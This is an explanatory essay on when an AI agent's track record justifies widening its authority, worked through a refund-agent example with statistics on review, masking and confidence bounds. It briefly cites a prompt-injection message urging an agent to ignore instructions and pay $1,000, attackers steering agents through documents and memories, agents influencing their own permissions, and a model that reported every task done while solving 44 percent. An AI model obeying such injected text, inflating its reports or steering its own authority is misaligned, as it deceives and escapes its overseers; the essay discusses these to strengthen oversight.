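# When past accuracy justifies giving an AI system authority in new conditions

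## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes three parts: a language model that decides what to do next, instructions that set out how the agent should behave, and *tools*, which are outside functions the agent uses to act, for example to send an email or pay a refund. Organisations often begin by having a person review and approve each action before it takes effect. If the work goes well, someone eventually proposes dropping the review or giving the agent harder work. The main argument for doing so is the agent's past accuracy, and the question is when that accuracy justifies the change.

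Consider a shop whose agent handles refund requests. The agent has issued 500 refunds under review, 480 to domestic customers and 20 to customers abroad, and nobody has recorded an error in any of them. The owner now proposes three grants, a *grant* being a decision to extend what the agent may do:

- domestic refunds without review;
- refunds for a business that is half cross-border;
- permanent closure of customer accounts.

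OpenAI's guide lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents because it involves judgement and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. An agent with a clean record is also most likely to encounter something new in these exceptions.

### The terms, applied to the refund agent

An *operation* is one completed piece of work by the system whose outcome someone can judge right or wrong. Here, an operation is one refund, and it is right if the shop owed the customer the money and the agent paid the correct amount.

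An *action class* is a set of actions similar enough in effect, and in how hard they are to undo, to share one record and one rule. All 500 refunds can start in one class, since each moves a sum of money that the shop can try to claim back. Closing an account belongs in another class. Drawing the line is partly a matter of judgement (a refund of $10,000 may deserve its own class), but a rough way to start is to follow OpenAI's guide, which advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it only reads data or also changes it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

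*Authority* is what the system may do, in which conditions, up to what limits and with how much human approval. The shop's agent currently has authority to issue refunds that an employee has approved. Authority is different from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability, and sorts the options by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer). If the shop stopped requiring review of domestic refunds, the employee would move from approver to observer for those refunds, but the agent itself would not change. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, distinguish competence (what the agent can infer or plan), affordance (what actions its software lets it express) and authority (what effects the surrounding system permits). The refund agent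 might be able to work out which accounts to close, and even have a function for closing them, without having the authority to close them.

*Conditions* are everything about the setting that can change how often the system errs: inputs, users, tools, review, incentives, and adversaries. Upgrading the language model changes the conditions, as does a new payment provider or a fraudster who has learned what to write to trick the system. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The reviewer is also a condition. An employee watched all 500 refunds go out, and that is part of the record.

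The *covered distribution* is the mix of conditions from which the past operations came, in the proportions in which those conditions occurred. The refund agent's covered distribution is 96 percent domestic and 4 percent cross-border refunds, all reviewed. The *target distribution* is the mix the system will meet if the owner makes the grant. If the grant covers domestic refunds without review, the target distribution is entirely domestic and unreviewed. If the grant is for the other business, it is half domestic and half cross-border.

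The proportions matter because an overall error rate is an average over the mix. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent errs on 0.2 percent of domestic refunds and on 4 percent of cross-border ones. Over the covered distribution its error rate is

0.96 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 4% ≈ 0.35%,

and over the half cross-border business it is

0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.1%,

about six times as high. The agent handles each kind of refund exactly as well as before.

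### Three premises

Anyone who argues from a good record to wider authority relies on three premises:

1. The error rate was low where people observed it.
2. That rate holds where the system will act.
3. The harm from the remaining errors is tolerable.

A *sound extension* is a grant for which all three premises hold, meaning that the stated evidence supports the error claim for the target distribution and the remaining risk is tolerable. The premises interact, because how low the error rate needs to be depends on how much harm one error does. A rate that is acceptable for small refunds may be far too high for decisions where an error does more harm. But evidence for one premise can't replace evidence for another. Even if a thousand more domestic refunds were carefully checked, the owner would still have to guess the error rate on foreign ones.

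Of the three grants, domestic refunds without review looks the safest, since the record holds 480 cases of the same kind. The record shows zero errors, but it includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it may have missed some. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose giving an agent more autonomy partly on the basis of a low *correction rate*, the share of its outputs that a human had to correct. They acknowledge that the rate can be low because the agent is competent or because the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They therefore propose monitoring the reviewer too, with periodic seeded checks, which are cases planted to see whether the reviewer catches them.

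The worry has some basis in practice. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users, who over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's newsletter piece *the human in the loop illusion* gives an approval rate of 93 percent for such requests. That rate alone doesn't show how reliable the agent is, because it could come from a careful reviewer checking an agent that is right 93 percent of the time or from a reviewer who approves nearly everything a much worse agent proposes. The shop's clean record is ambiguous in the same way until someone finds out how the employee reviewed.

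The case for removing the review also depends partly on the second premise, because removing it changes the conditions. If the employee sometimes fixed a refund before it went out and never logged the correction, the clean record reflects the work of both the agent and the employee, and the agent will now have to work without those corrections.

For the business that is half cross-border, the observed rate may not carry over. The owner has only 20 relevant cases, and 20 clean cases rule out much less than 480 do. The domestic refunds cannot safely be used to make up the difference. Suppose the payment system expects amounts in the currency's smallest unit, and the agent multiplies every amount by 100. Every dollar refund will be correct, but every yen refund will be 100 times too large, because the yen has no subunit in use. If none of the 20 foreign customers paid in yen, the record will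 not show the error.

*Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (2026) describes agents that acquire skills by passing verification tests. It acknowledges that an action can pass on the sampled inputs and fail elsewhere, so the method's evidence score is not a calibrated probability of future correctness. One step in the paper's test environment converts amounts recorded in yuan, cents or hundreds of yuan.

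For this grant, the owner needs *representativeness*, the claim that past operations resemble the target distribution in the respects that affect error. Other similarities matter little. For example, two businesses may sell the same shoes at the same prices but in different currencies, and only the currency matters for this fault.

The premise that harm is tolerable is weakest for account closure. A wrong refund costs the shop a known sum, some of which it may recover. If closure is permanent, a customer whose account is wrongly closed loses their purchase history and perhaps stored credit. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it. It identifies an important step where people stop approving single actions and only set goals and limits in advance. Until then, human supervision and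 the ability to reverse the agent's actions limit the damage from its mistakes. Afterwards, the agent may take irreversible actions without approval, so its design has to ensure that it acts correctly.

The closure proposal is also weak on the other two premises. The record contains no closures, so it provides no observed error rate for them. This gap is easy to overlook because the agent has not changed and has performed well. Zhang and Zhang describe the same situation for a coding agent that moves from editing and testing code to publishing it. The model, the surrounding software and the list of tools can all stay the same, but publishing has consequences that no earlier action had.

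### What other fields call the problem

Experimental researchers use the term *external validity* for whether a result holds outside the study that produced it. Software testers have adopted the term too. *Skill Coverage* (2026), a paper on testing the reusable skills that agents load for particular tasks, uses it to warn that results from 87 tasks and five combinations of agent and model do not represent all agents or all domains. In machine learning, the usual term is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build or evaluate a system and the data it later meets. Reliability engineers use an *operational profile*, a list of what users ask of a system and how often, and they attach a failure rate to a profile because the rate may be different under another one. None of these terms has become standard across fields, and all three bear mainly on the second premise. Each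 field treats the questions of whether the record is honest and whether the owner can live with the remaining errors under other headings, which is one reason an argument from past accuracy can look complete to a specialist when it is incomplete.

### Why the question is pressing now

When a system only gives advice, the person acting on it may catch a mistake, but an agent with tools can carry out the mistake itself. Some deployments deal with this by setting an agent's permissions independently of its track record. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service through which scientists run AI agents on shared computers. An agent there can do only what its user is allowed to do, and actions that change the state of the system go through approval controls.

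Other published proposals tie permissions to performance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would let agents hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse, based on attributes such as a safety certification or a reputation score above some threshold. For high-stakes domains, it proposes permissions that adapt to the risk. Weber and Taneja promote an agent skill by skill, and only with a recorded human sign-off. A reputation score summarizes past performance in one number, so proposals of this kind depend on all three premises, whether or not the premises are stated.

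Meanwhile, users are extending authority without any scheme. Resilient Cyber reports that, in an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act with full automatic approval roughly 20 percent of the time, and that the figure passes 40 percent by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users in the same research also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, so they may be swapping one form of supervision for another. We can't tell from these figures whether the extra trust was warranted, because they count approvals and interruptions but not errors. People who stay for 750 sessions are also, presumably, those for whom the tool had been working.

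### Performance, assurance and authority

The refund owner infers "it may act alone" directly from "it made no errors." *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) divides that inference into two steps by treating observed performance, assurance and authority as three different things.

*Observed performance* is what happened, such as 500 refunds with no recorded error. *Assurance* is a claim that the evidence supports under present conditions, for example that the agent errs on fewer than 1 in 100 domestic refunds with its current model and tools. *Authority* is a decision about permission, such as letting the agent issue domestic refunds of up to $200 without review. The person in charge makes that decision under a policy. Two owners with the same records and assurance may reasonably decide differently, because one can absorb losses that would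 ruin the other.

Between performance and assurance Shajari places a test. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

where *X*ₜ stands for the state of the system and its surroundings at that time. Evidence can pass the first half and fail the second. If the shop changes its payment provider, the 480 domestic refunds remain perfectly good facts about what the agent did, but they may no longer bear on what it will do. Shajari's own example is an agent that trades successfully with simulated money. Its results may support claims about how well it builds a strategy and keeps to simulated limits. They do not fully support claims about live markets, where orders fill only in part, providers fail and losses are real.

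The scheme's formal model leaves out representativeness, which matters most for the half cross-border business. Shajari acknowledges this omission, and that valid and applicable evidence can still fail to predict how an agent will behave where it will use its authority. The experiments, on a prototype for stock trading, test withdrawing authority when conditions worsen and restoring it afterwards, but not expanding it from a lower starting point, as all three refund grants do. The distinction helps sort an argument into parts but doesn't measure how strong any part is.

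Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, examines the step from assurance to authority and argues that aggregate performance can never authorise an action. He proposes mandatory checks instead, any one of which blocks the action if it fails or if its result is unknown. On 174 constructed cases involving a coding agent, a rule that added up risk signals and compared the total with a threshold let through 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked. However, the weights and threshold came from a published example, and after tuning in hindsight the additive rule matched the mandatory checks on every case. On a further set of cases, which a model from another vendor wrote without seeing the rules, the mandatory checks let through 35 of 79. The cases are synthetic, so the rates mean little outside the study, but the reason for the failures applies more widely: no decision rule, additive or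 strict, can respond to a danger that nothing measures. If the shop has never checked how its employee carries out reviews, or has never seen a refund in yen, a stricter threshold on the overall error rate will not help.

Zhang and Zhang let performance adjust an agent's authority only beneath a ceiling that the user fixes in advance and that good performance cannot raise. They add this limit because test results and task histories often come from the same session that would gain authority from them, which gives the agent some influence over its own permissions. The shop's owner, for example, could set the ceiling at refunds and review fewer of them as the agent builds a clean record. Even after 50,000 clean refunds, the agent could not close accounts unless the owner issued a new grant for it.

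## Stating the request and collecting the operations that bear on it

"Let the agent handle refunds on its own" is too vague to compare with a record. It leaves open whether the agent may pay in any currency, whether there is a maximum amount, and whether an employee still sees the larger refunds. So the first step is to rewrite the proposal as the set of actions that would become permitted if the owner agreed.

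### What would newly be permitted

Shajari makes this set the trigger for demanding evidence. Take a *request* to be one action the agent asks to carry out, together with every detail that matters for permission, such as the amount, the recipient, the currency and whether a person has approved it. Let *Q*(*A*) be the set of all requests that authority *A* permits. The promotion condition is then

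*Q*(*A* new) ∖ *Q*(*A* old) ≠ ∅ ⟹ Promote(*E*, *C*, *X*).

The left side holds if the new authority permits at least one consequential request that the old one did not. In that case the proposal must pass the owner's promotion test, which depends on the evidence *E*, the claims *C* that *E* supports, and the state *X* of the system and its surroundings after the change. *E* contains only evidence that passes Shajari's test of validity and applicability for that state.

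The condition applies only when the owner expands the system's authority. An owner who lowers a limit or adds an approval step permits nothing new and needs no evidence. Zhang and Zhang's scheme has the same asymmetry. Shajari treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so the owner may refuse a request that meets it.

Writing the request as a set also shows which operations are new when the owner expands the agent's authority in one area and reduces it in another. Suppose the owner raises the limit on domestic refunds from $200 to $500 but stops the agent from sending payments to customers abroad. The agent may well move less money than before, but the owner still needs evidence about domestic refunds between $200 and $500 because those are new.

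The exercise reveals a problem with the proposal that looked safest, domestic refunds without review. At present the agent may pay a domestic customer $60 after an employee approves, and the grant would let it pay the same amount without approval. These are different requests, so the agent has never taken any of the actions the grant would add. The 480 past domestic refunds were all reviewed, so they support the grant only as far as someone can work out from them what the agent would have paid by itself. Most of the effort of collecting a record goes into working that out.

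The written list of operations may also be shorter than what the software allows. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft that proposes a standard way for banks to describe their agents, would have each institution list the classes of action an agent may and may not take, then check the list against the agent's actual credentials. In its example, a policy specifies read-only access but the credential can also write. Similarly, a shop might find that the payment key it issued for refunds can also send money to any bank account. Unless someone narrows the key, those transfers belong on the list too, as do side effects. Zhang and Zhang's safety proof assumes that a request declares every effect the action has. If the refund function also cancels the customer's subscription, the owner is being asked to permit cancellations as well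 as refunds.

### A separate record for each action class

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on running AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026) says that authority should widen one class of action at a time, with a separate record for each class. Her example compares restarting a service with replacing a credential. A team can usually reverse a bad restart with another restart, but a bad credential change can lock the operators out of the tools they need for the recovery. She argues that hundreds of clean restarts therefore establish nothing about replacing credentials.

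Pooling the classes can also hide a change in both. Suppose an agent performs 900 restarts and 100 database changes each month. In the first month it gets 96 percent of the restarts and 90 percent of the database changes right, which makes 864 + 90 = 954 successes. In the second month the rates are 98 percent and 72 percent, which makes 882 + 72 = 954 successes. The overall rate stays at 95.4 percent even though the agent has become far worse at database changes, the riskier task.

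Hsu and colleagues offer a ready-made list of twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard an action is to undo:

1. reading and retrieving;
2. analysing and computing;
3. drafting for a person;
4. recommending or routing;
5. writing to internal records;
6. committing internal changes, such as merging code or closing a case;
7. communicating with people outside;
8. bounded transactions, such as blocking a card;
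9. moving funds;
10. filing with a regulator;
11. changing access or infrastructure;
12. creating other agents or delegating to them.

A single refund involves four kinds of action. The agent reads the order, computes the amount, moves the money and writes to the customer. An entry marked "refund handled successfully" combines these into one result. If the agent paid the right sum but promised the customer a second refund in the email, the owner needs to know which part failed.

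Hsu and colleagues make their reliability claim about a whole deployment and record the amount of human approval on a separate scale. Jarmak instead asks that every rate refer to one action class at one level of autonomy. The shop's first record would then carry a label such as "domestic refunds, each approved by an employee". Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, similarly propose that companies attach trust to skills rather than agents. The same sales agent could assess leads unsupervised but only draft contract terms, and refunds above a threshold would still need approval however well the agent did elsewhere.

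None of these works measured whether separate records lead to better decisions. Larsen and Moghaddam describe theirs as a position paper and leave open how outcomes should move a skill from one level to the next. Jarmak says that her protocol rests on one practitioner's article and one controlled study of how well reviewers understand an agent. The case for separate records rests on reasoning about how errors arise. Each division also leaves fewer operations in each record, so an owner who splits 500 refunds by product, country and payment method will have dozens of records too small to use.

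It helps to fix the classes before looking at the results, because anyone who defines them afterwards can put the failures in a separate class and report no errors in the others. It also helps to count failures as evidence about more classes than successes. An agent that confuses two customers while paying refunds may well confuse them while closing accounts, so that error is a reason to doubt it in both classes, even though 480 correct refunds are not a reason to trust it with closures.

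### Operations that never reach the record

Once the class is fixed, someone has to pull its operations from the log. The obvious query returns only completed refunds, so it misses cases the agent started and abandoned, proposals a reviewer rejected, and proposals that expired before anyone looked at them. Jarmak calls this survivorship bias, since the failures disappear before anyone computes a rate. One sign of it is that more cases were assigned to the agent than appear in the record. Another is that staff keep finding half-finished drafts in cases they take over.

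The fix is to open an entry when a case reaches the agent rather than when the agent finishes it. Jarmak says the entry should hold the proposed action, the level of autonomy in force, the reviewer's decision, any change the reviewer made, the outcome, and any later reversal or incident. Each class also needs its own definition of a right outcome. A restart has failed if the service stayed down, even if the command ran without an error. For a refund, the payment provider's confirmation shows that the money moved, but not that the shop owed it.

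### A 98 percent approval rate, taken apart

Suppose another shop reports that its employees approve 98 percent of its agent's refund proposals. Jarmak mentions a practitioner's article that suggests roughly 95 percent as the point for widening authority. The article means approvals *without any change*, and she notes that it reports no measurement behind the figure. An owner who overlooks the qualification will think the agent has passed. Here is the full log, with invented numbers:

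| What happened to the case | Cases |
|---|---:|
| The agent gave up and staff finished the case | 60 |
| The proposal expired before anyone reviewed it | 40 |
| An employee rejected the proposal | 18 |
| An employee corrected the amount or the recipient, then approved | 90 |
| An employee changed only the wording of the message, then approved | 36 |
| An employee approved it unchanged, and it later proved wrong | 27 |
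| An employee approved it unchanged, and it was right | 729 |
| **All cases given to the agent** | **1,000** |

Employees approved 882 of the 900 proposals they reviewed, which gives the 98 percent. Jarmak distinguishes this figure from the *unmodified approval rate*, the share of reviewed proposals that a person approved without changes, which here is 756 out of 900, or 84 percent. Only 729 of those 756 were also correct, so unmodified correct proposals were 81 percent of what employees reviewed and 73 percent of what the agent was given.

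Which of these numbers matters depends on the request. If the owner wants to drop review, the relevant number is how often the agent would have paid wrongly. The 36 proposals with a reworded message count as right if their payments were right, since wording doesn't affect payment. The wrong ones are the 18 rejected, the 90 corrected and the 27 that review missed, which make 135 out of 900, or 15 percent. The 60 abandoned cases took up staff time but would not have produced a wrong payment. The 40 expired proposals are more worrying because they would have gone out without review. Until someone judges them, the error rate over all 940 proposals lies between 135/940 and 175/940, about 14 to 19 percent.

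The example puts the 90 corrections and the 36 wording edits in separate rows, which many logs don't do. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after fixing its time window or the environment it will run in. The approval rate is then 100 percent, even though an agent acting alone would make a serious error every time. If a log stores only "approved with changes", a reader can't distinguish this case from one where the reviewer fixes commas, so the log has to keep the text of the change. She also wants the categories of change settled before anyone computes the rates, along with a procedure for checking that different people classify the same change the same way.

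### When approval stands in for correctness

The 27 wrong refunds in the example passed because an employee approved them. If the shop had looked no further than the approval, it would have counted them as successes. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking for signs of this problem in how long reviewers take over each decision, how often they edit, and how often they reject. If nearly every approval comes within seconds and nobody ever edits, the approvals carry little information about the agent. Jarmak adds that when unmodified approvals and reversals both rise, the reviewers have probably become less careful while the agent stayed the same or got worse.

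Asking reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to fix this. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people accepted fewer wrong AI outputs when checking took less effort or when they had more to lose from a mistake. A screen that shows the order, the payment and the proposed refund side by side may therefore help more than a reminder to be careful.

To find out how much the reviewers miss, Hsu and colleagues, like Weber and Taneja, would plant wrong proposals and intercept them before they take effect. But planted errors test only the reviewers, and only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A more direct method is to draw a random sample of approved refunds and have a second person work out each one from the order and the returns policy, without seeing the agent's proposal. The share of errors in that sample can then be used to correct the overall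 count.

Under the scheme of Hsu and colleagues, a deployment whose logs show reflexive approval doesn't count as human-approved, even if its settings require approval. If the shop's review was careless, the agent was in effect already operating alone. The past conditions would then be more like the proposed ones, which helps the owner's case for dropping review. But nobody would have been checking the refunds, so the absence of recorded errors would be much weaker evidence of the agent's accuracy.

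### Corrections credited to the agent

A careful reviewer distorts the record in a different way, since part of the credit for the correct refunds belongs to the employee. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*. He distinguishes the *raw* success rate, the share of the agent's outputs that were right before anyone touched them, from the *corrected* rate, the share that were right afterwards. If the reviewer catches and fixes a fraction *c* of the errors, then

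corrected = raw + (1 − raw) × *c*.

Dividing the corrected rate by the raw rate gives a *masking index*, which is 1 when the reviewer adds nothing. In the example above, the raw rate over the 900 reviewed proposals is 85 percent. The employees stopped or fixed 108 of the 135 errors, so *c* is 0.8, the corrected rate is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 97 percent, and the index is about 1.14. A second shop, whose agent has a raw rate of 94 percent and whose reviewer catches half the errors, would also have a corrected rate of 97 percent. The corrected rate alone doesn't show that, without review, the first shop would see errors in 15 percent of its refunds and the second in 6 percent.

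In Azevedo's illustration, the raw success rate is 66.7 percent and a reviewer catches 70 percent of errors, which gives a corrected rate of 90 percent and an index of 1.35. Part of the gap between the two rates comes from the choice to let old evidence fade towards zero, which lowers the raw rate below the agent's true success rate of 80 percent. Starting from 80 percent, the same reviewer would bring the corrected rate to 94 percent and the index to about 1.18.

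These figures come from a model, not a working organisation. Azevedo also reports a software workflow of 2,400 items, in which the review stage has a raw rate of 62 percent and a corrected rate of 90 percent, but he describes it as reconstructed and only "semi-real". The remaining tests are simulations. In one, a policy that sets the agent's authority from a single success rate, without separating raw from corrected, grants 36 percent too much authority. The simulator uses the same equations as the theory, the reviewer's catch rate never changes, and the agents do not adapt to being reviewed. Azevedo states that the validation is synthetic. An owner therefore can't use the results to estimate how large masking is likely to be in practice. The distinction between the two rates still holds, because it follows from the definitions.

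The remedy is to store each proposal before the reviewer can edit it and to judge that version. However, Azevedo classes the raw rate as only partly observable and warns of leakage, where human corrections get into data that is supposed to be raw. At the shop, an employee might tidy up the customer's address or delete a duplicate order before the agent receives the case. The stored proposal would then be right because of work that isn't attributed to anyone in the log. One sign of this is that results dip when a particular employee is on holiday. Jarmak points out that a series of operations reviewed by one person measures the person and the system together, so it is worth breaking the record down by reviewer even when the overall rate looks steady.

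### Outcomes seen only for the cases someone let through

The count in the example treats all 18 rejections as correct, but nobody knows whether they were. When an employee rejects a refund, the shop may never learn whether the customer's claim was valid, because it never made the payment that would have settled the question.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper about judging algorithms against human decisions. In one of their cases, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail before trial. If the judge refuses, the court never finds out whether the defendant would have returned. The judge also notices things that the data leave out, such as how the defendant behaves in court. Two defendants with identical data may therefore differ in a way that explains why the judge released one and jailed the other, so nobody can safely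 use what the released defendant did to predict what the jailed one would have done.

The shop has the same problem. Suppose an employee recognises the names of a few customers who repeatedly claim that parcels never arrived, and rejects their refunds. The agent proposed paying all of them. If the owner calculates the agent's accuracy from refunds with a known outcome, those cases drop out, leaving only refunds the employee has already screened. The agent would have to decide cases like these as soon as the employee left. One sign of this problem in the data is that empty outcome fields cluster in rejected cases. Another is that, if several reviewers have similar caseloads, the strict ones tend to have fewer bad outcomes among the refunds they approve.

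A partial solution, which the 2017 paper calls contraction, uses differences in strictness between reviewers. It requires cases to be assigned to reviewers more or less at random. The analyst starts with the cases that the most lenient reviewer let through, since their outcomes are known, and has the system refuse more of them, riskiest first, until the total number refused matches that of a stricter reviewer. The analyst then compares how many bad outcomes remain under the system and under the stricter reviewer. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) applies the same reasoning to bail decisions in New York City.

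Contraction can show how well the system would refuse additional cases, but it gives no information about the cases that even the most lenient reviewer refused. The owner has to find those outcomes another way, for example by asking the courier for proof of delivery on every rejected refund. Where a mistake costs little, the shop could also pay a small random share of the refunds that its employees would have rejected and see what happens, but it could not reasonably do the same with account closures.

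### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

Some errors are discovered only long after the refund. Until then they are logged as successes, so the most recent months look best in almost any record. If the error rate appears to be falling, the owner should check whether the agent has improved or recent errors have yet to be discovered.

Jarmak asks that a late outcome be recorded against the original operation, so a March refund that proves wrong in June counts as a March error. The shop also needs a waiting period. If nearly all errors surface within 60 days, the shop should count only operations at least 60 days old, even though this leaves a smaller record when the owner wants to decide.

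Waiting does not reveal errors that nobody has a reason to report. A customer will complain about a refund that is $40 too low but probably not about one that is $40 too high. A record built on complaints can therefore make an agent that regularly overpays look very accurate. The shop can find these errors only by looking for them, for example by checking refunds against the original orders each month.

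### Easy cases

A record can be complete and correctly judged and still come from unusually easy work. Many organisations sensibly start by sending an agent the simple cases and keeping the difficult ones for staff. It is then misleading to quote the agent's success rate as if it described the whole queue. The agent can also filter out difficult cases itself. If it gives up whenever a customer's message is confusing, the cases it finishes will be the clear ones.

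When Azevedo's optimisation selects which tasks to delegate, it can meet its quality target by delegating only a small set that the agent already does well. To prevent this, he suggests requiring the delegated tasks to cover some minimum amount of valuable work.

Comparing the agent's cases with everything that came in over the same period can show whether the agent has been getting easier ones. At the shop, the agent's refunds might be smaller, involve one item instead of several, and come from customers with no earlier disputes. The log should record those features and why each case went to the agent or to staff. A stronger solution is to send the agent a random sample of the whole queue, with review still in place, and keep a separate record of that sample. Alternatively, the owner can leave the existing record as it is and request authority only over the kind of case the agent has been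 getting. That works as long as the rule that selects the easy cases stays in force after authority is granted.

### Evidence that the agent produces about itself

Agents produce much of the record of their own performance. They mark tasks as finished, summarise what they did and, in software work, often write the tests that their code has to pass. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs across 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in every one of its trials, but an external check showed that it had solved 44 percent of them. Counting submissions as successes would have given that model a success rate of 100 percent.

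This can happen without dishonesty, since an agent that misreads a task will often misread its own result in the same way. There is also the incentive problem that led Zhang and Zhang to their fixed ceiling. They also describe how attackers can steer an agent through the documents, tools and stored memories it uses, so the one seeking authority may be an attacker rather than the agent. They conclude that self-produced evidence, such as test passes and a low error rate, may still be useful for judging ordinary reliability, but that it adds no protection beyond the ceiling against an agent or attacker working to gain authority. A tighter limit requires at least one piece of evidence that the session cannot produce, such as an outside attestation, a result from an evaluator that someone else controls, or a new signature from a person.

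For each entry in the record, the owner should ask who wrote it and whether the agent could have changed it. At the shop, a line in the payment provider's statement is better evidence of a refund than the agent's note that it paid one. Comparing the two on a sample of cases shows how far the notes can be trusted. Shajari lists other suitable sources, including protected logs, tests the agent has not seen, and human review. He requires only that the agent cannot decide by itself that its evidence is good enough, so the sources need not all belong to separate organisations. Larsen and Moghaddam apply the same idea to the permission itself by barring language-model agents from writing to the field that stores a skill's trust level. An automatic rule may lower that level, but only a person may raise it.

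Sources in separate custody are not necessarily independent. Shajari warns that they may share infrastructure, data or ways of failing. If the shop checks its agent's refunds with a second AI system that reads the same faulty order database, both can reach the same wrong amount, and their agreement will be recorded as a confirmed success.

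## What a count of past successes shows when conditions stay the same

Suppose the shop's log now contains every refund the agent proposed, a second person has checked each one against the order, and all 500 were right. Suppose also that the agent will keep working under the same conditions, which in practice would need separate evidence. The owner still can't conclude that the error rate is zero. An agent that gets one refund in a thousand wrong on average would get 500 in a row right about 61 percent of the time.

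Software can have an error rate even though a program handles any particular input either correctly or incorrectly. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the errors do too. A language model adds a second source of chance, because it can give different answers to the same message.

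### A record without errors

Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets any one operation wrong. If the operations are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for another, the chance that *n* operations all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a 1 percent error rate would produce 500 clean refunds only about 0.7 percent of the time, so 500 clean refunds are strong evidence against a rate that high, but little evidence against a rate of 0.1 percent.

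By convention, the line between the two falls where a record this clean would occur 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This value is the *upper confidence bound*, the highest error rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence. It is close to 3/*n* for all but the smallest records, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small.

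| Operations, all correct | Upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 480 | 0.62% | 0.63% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The shop's 20 cross-border refunds are therefore compatible with an agent that gets nearly one in seven of them wrong. They are a *thin count*, a record too small to rule out error rates above what the owner can tolerate, even if it contains no errors. An owner who can tolerate one wrong domestic refund in 100 needs 299 clean ones, and the shop has 480. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean refunds.

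The 95 percent confidence level means that a bound calculated this way will be at or above the true error rate at least 95 percent of the time, provided the number of operations is chosen beforehand. Concluding that this particular agent has a 95 percent chance of having an error rate below 0.6 percent requires a further assumption.

### A record with errors

If 10 of the 500 refunds were wrong, the observed error rate is 2 percent, but the true rate could be higher and the shop merely lucky. The reasoning is the same as before. The bound is the value of *p* at which 10 or fewer errors in 500 would occur only 5 percent of the time. For *k* errors in *n* operations, that means solving

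Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* operations go wrong. Statisticians call the solution the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound. A spreadsheet gives it as BETA.INV(0.95, *k*+1, *n*−*k*).

| Errors in 500 operations | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.95% |
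| 2 | 0.4% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.4% |

A single error makes a large difference to a small record. To claim an error rate below 1 percent, the owner needs 299 operations with no errors, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

An owner who finds an error will usually fix its cause, perhaps by rewriting an instruction, and may then want to remove the error from the count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is unsafe because a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse than the old one it might be. In practice the corrected agent needs a new count, because the only way they see to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without the fix causing a failure.

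Fixing errors one at a time also brings diminishing returns, because the most common faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

### Starting from a prior belief

The owner needs a Bayesian calculation to say how likely the agent's error rate is to be below 1 percent. The calculation starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the owner believed about the error rate before seeing the record, and updates it with the outcomes.

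The result depends on the prior, especially when errors are few. If the owner starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then after 500 clean refunds there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 0.60 percent, almost exactly the earlier bound. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near the extremes and gives a bound of 0.38 percent. People use both priors to express ignorance, but the second gives a bound more than a third lower on the same record. With 10 errors in 500 refunds, the bounds are closer, at 3.4 and 3.2 percent, because the data now influence the result more than the prior does.

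The Bayesian approach also answers a question closer to the owner's decision, which is how long the clean run will last. With the first prior, the chance that the next *m* operations all go right after *n* clean ones is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

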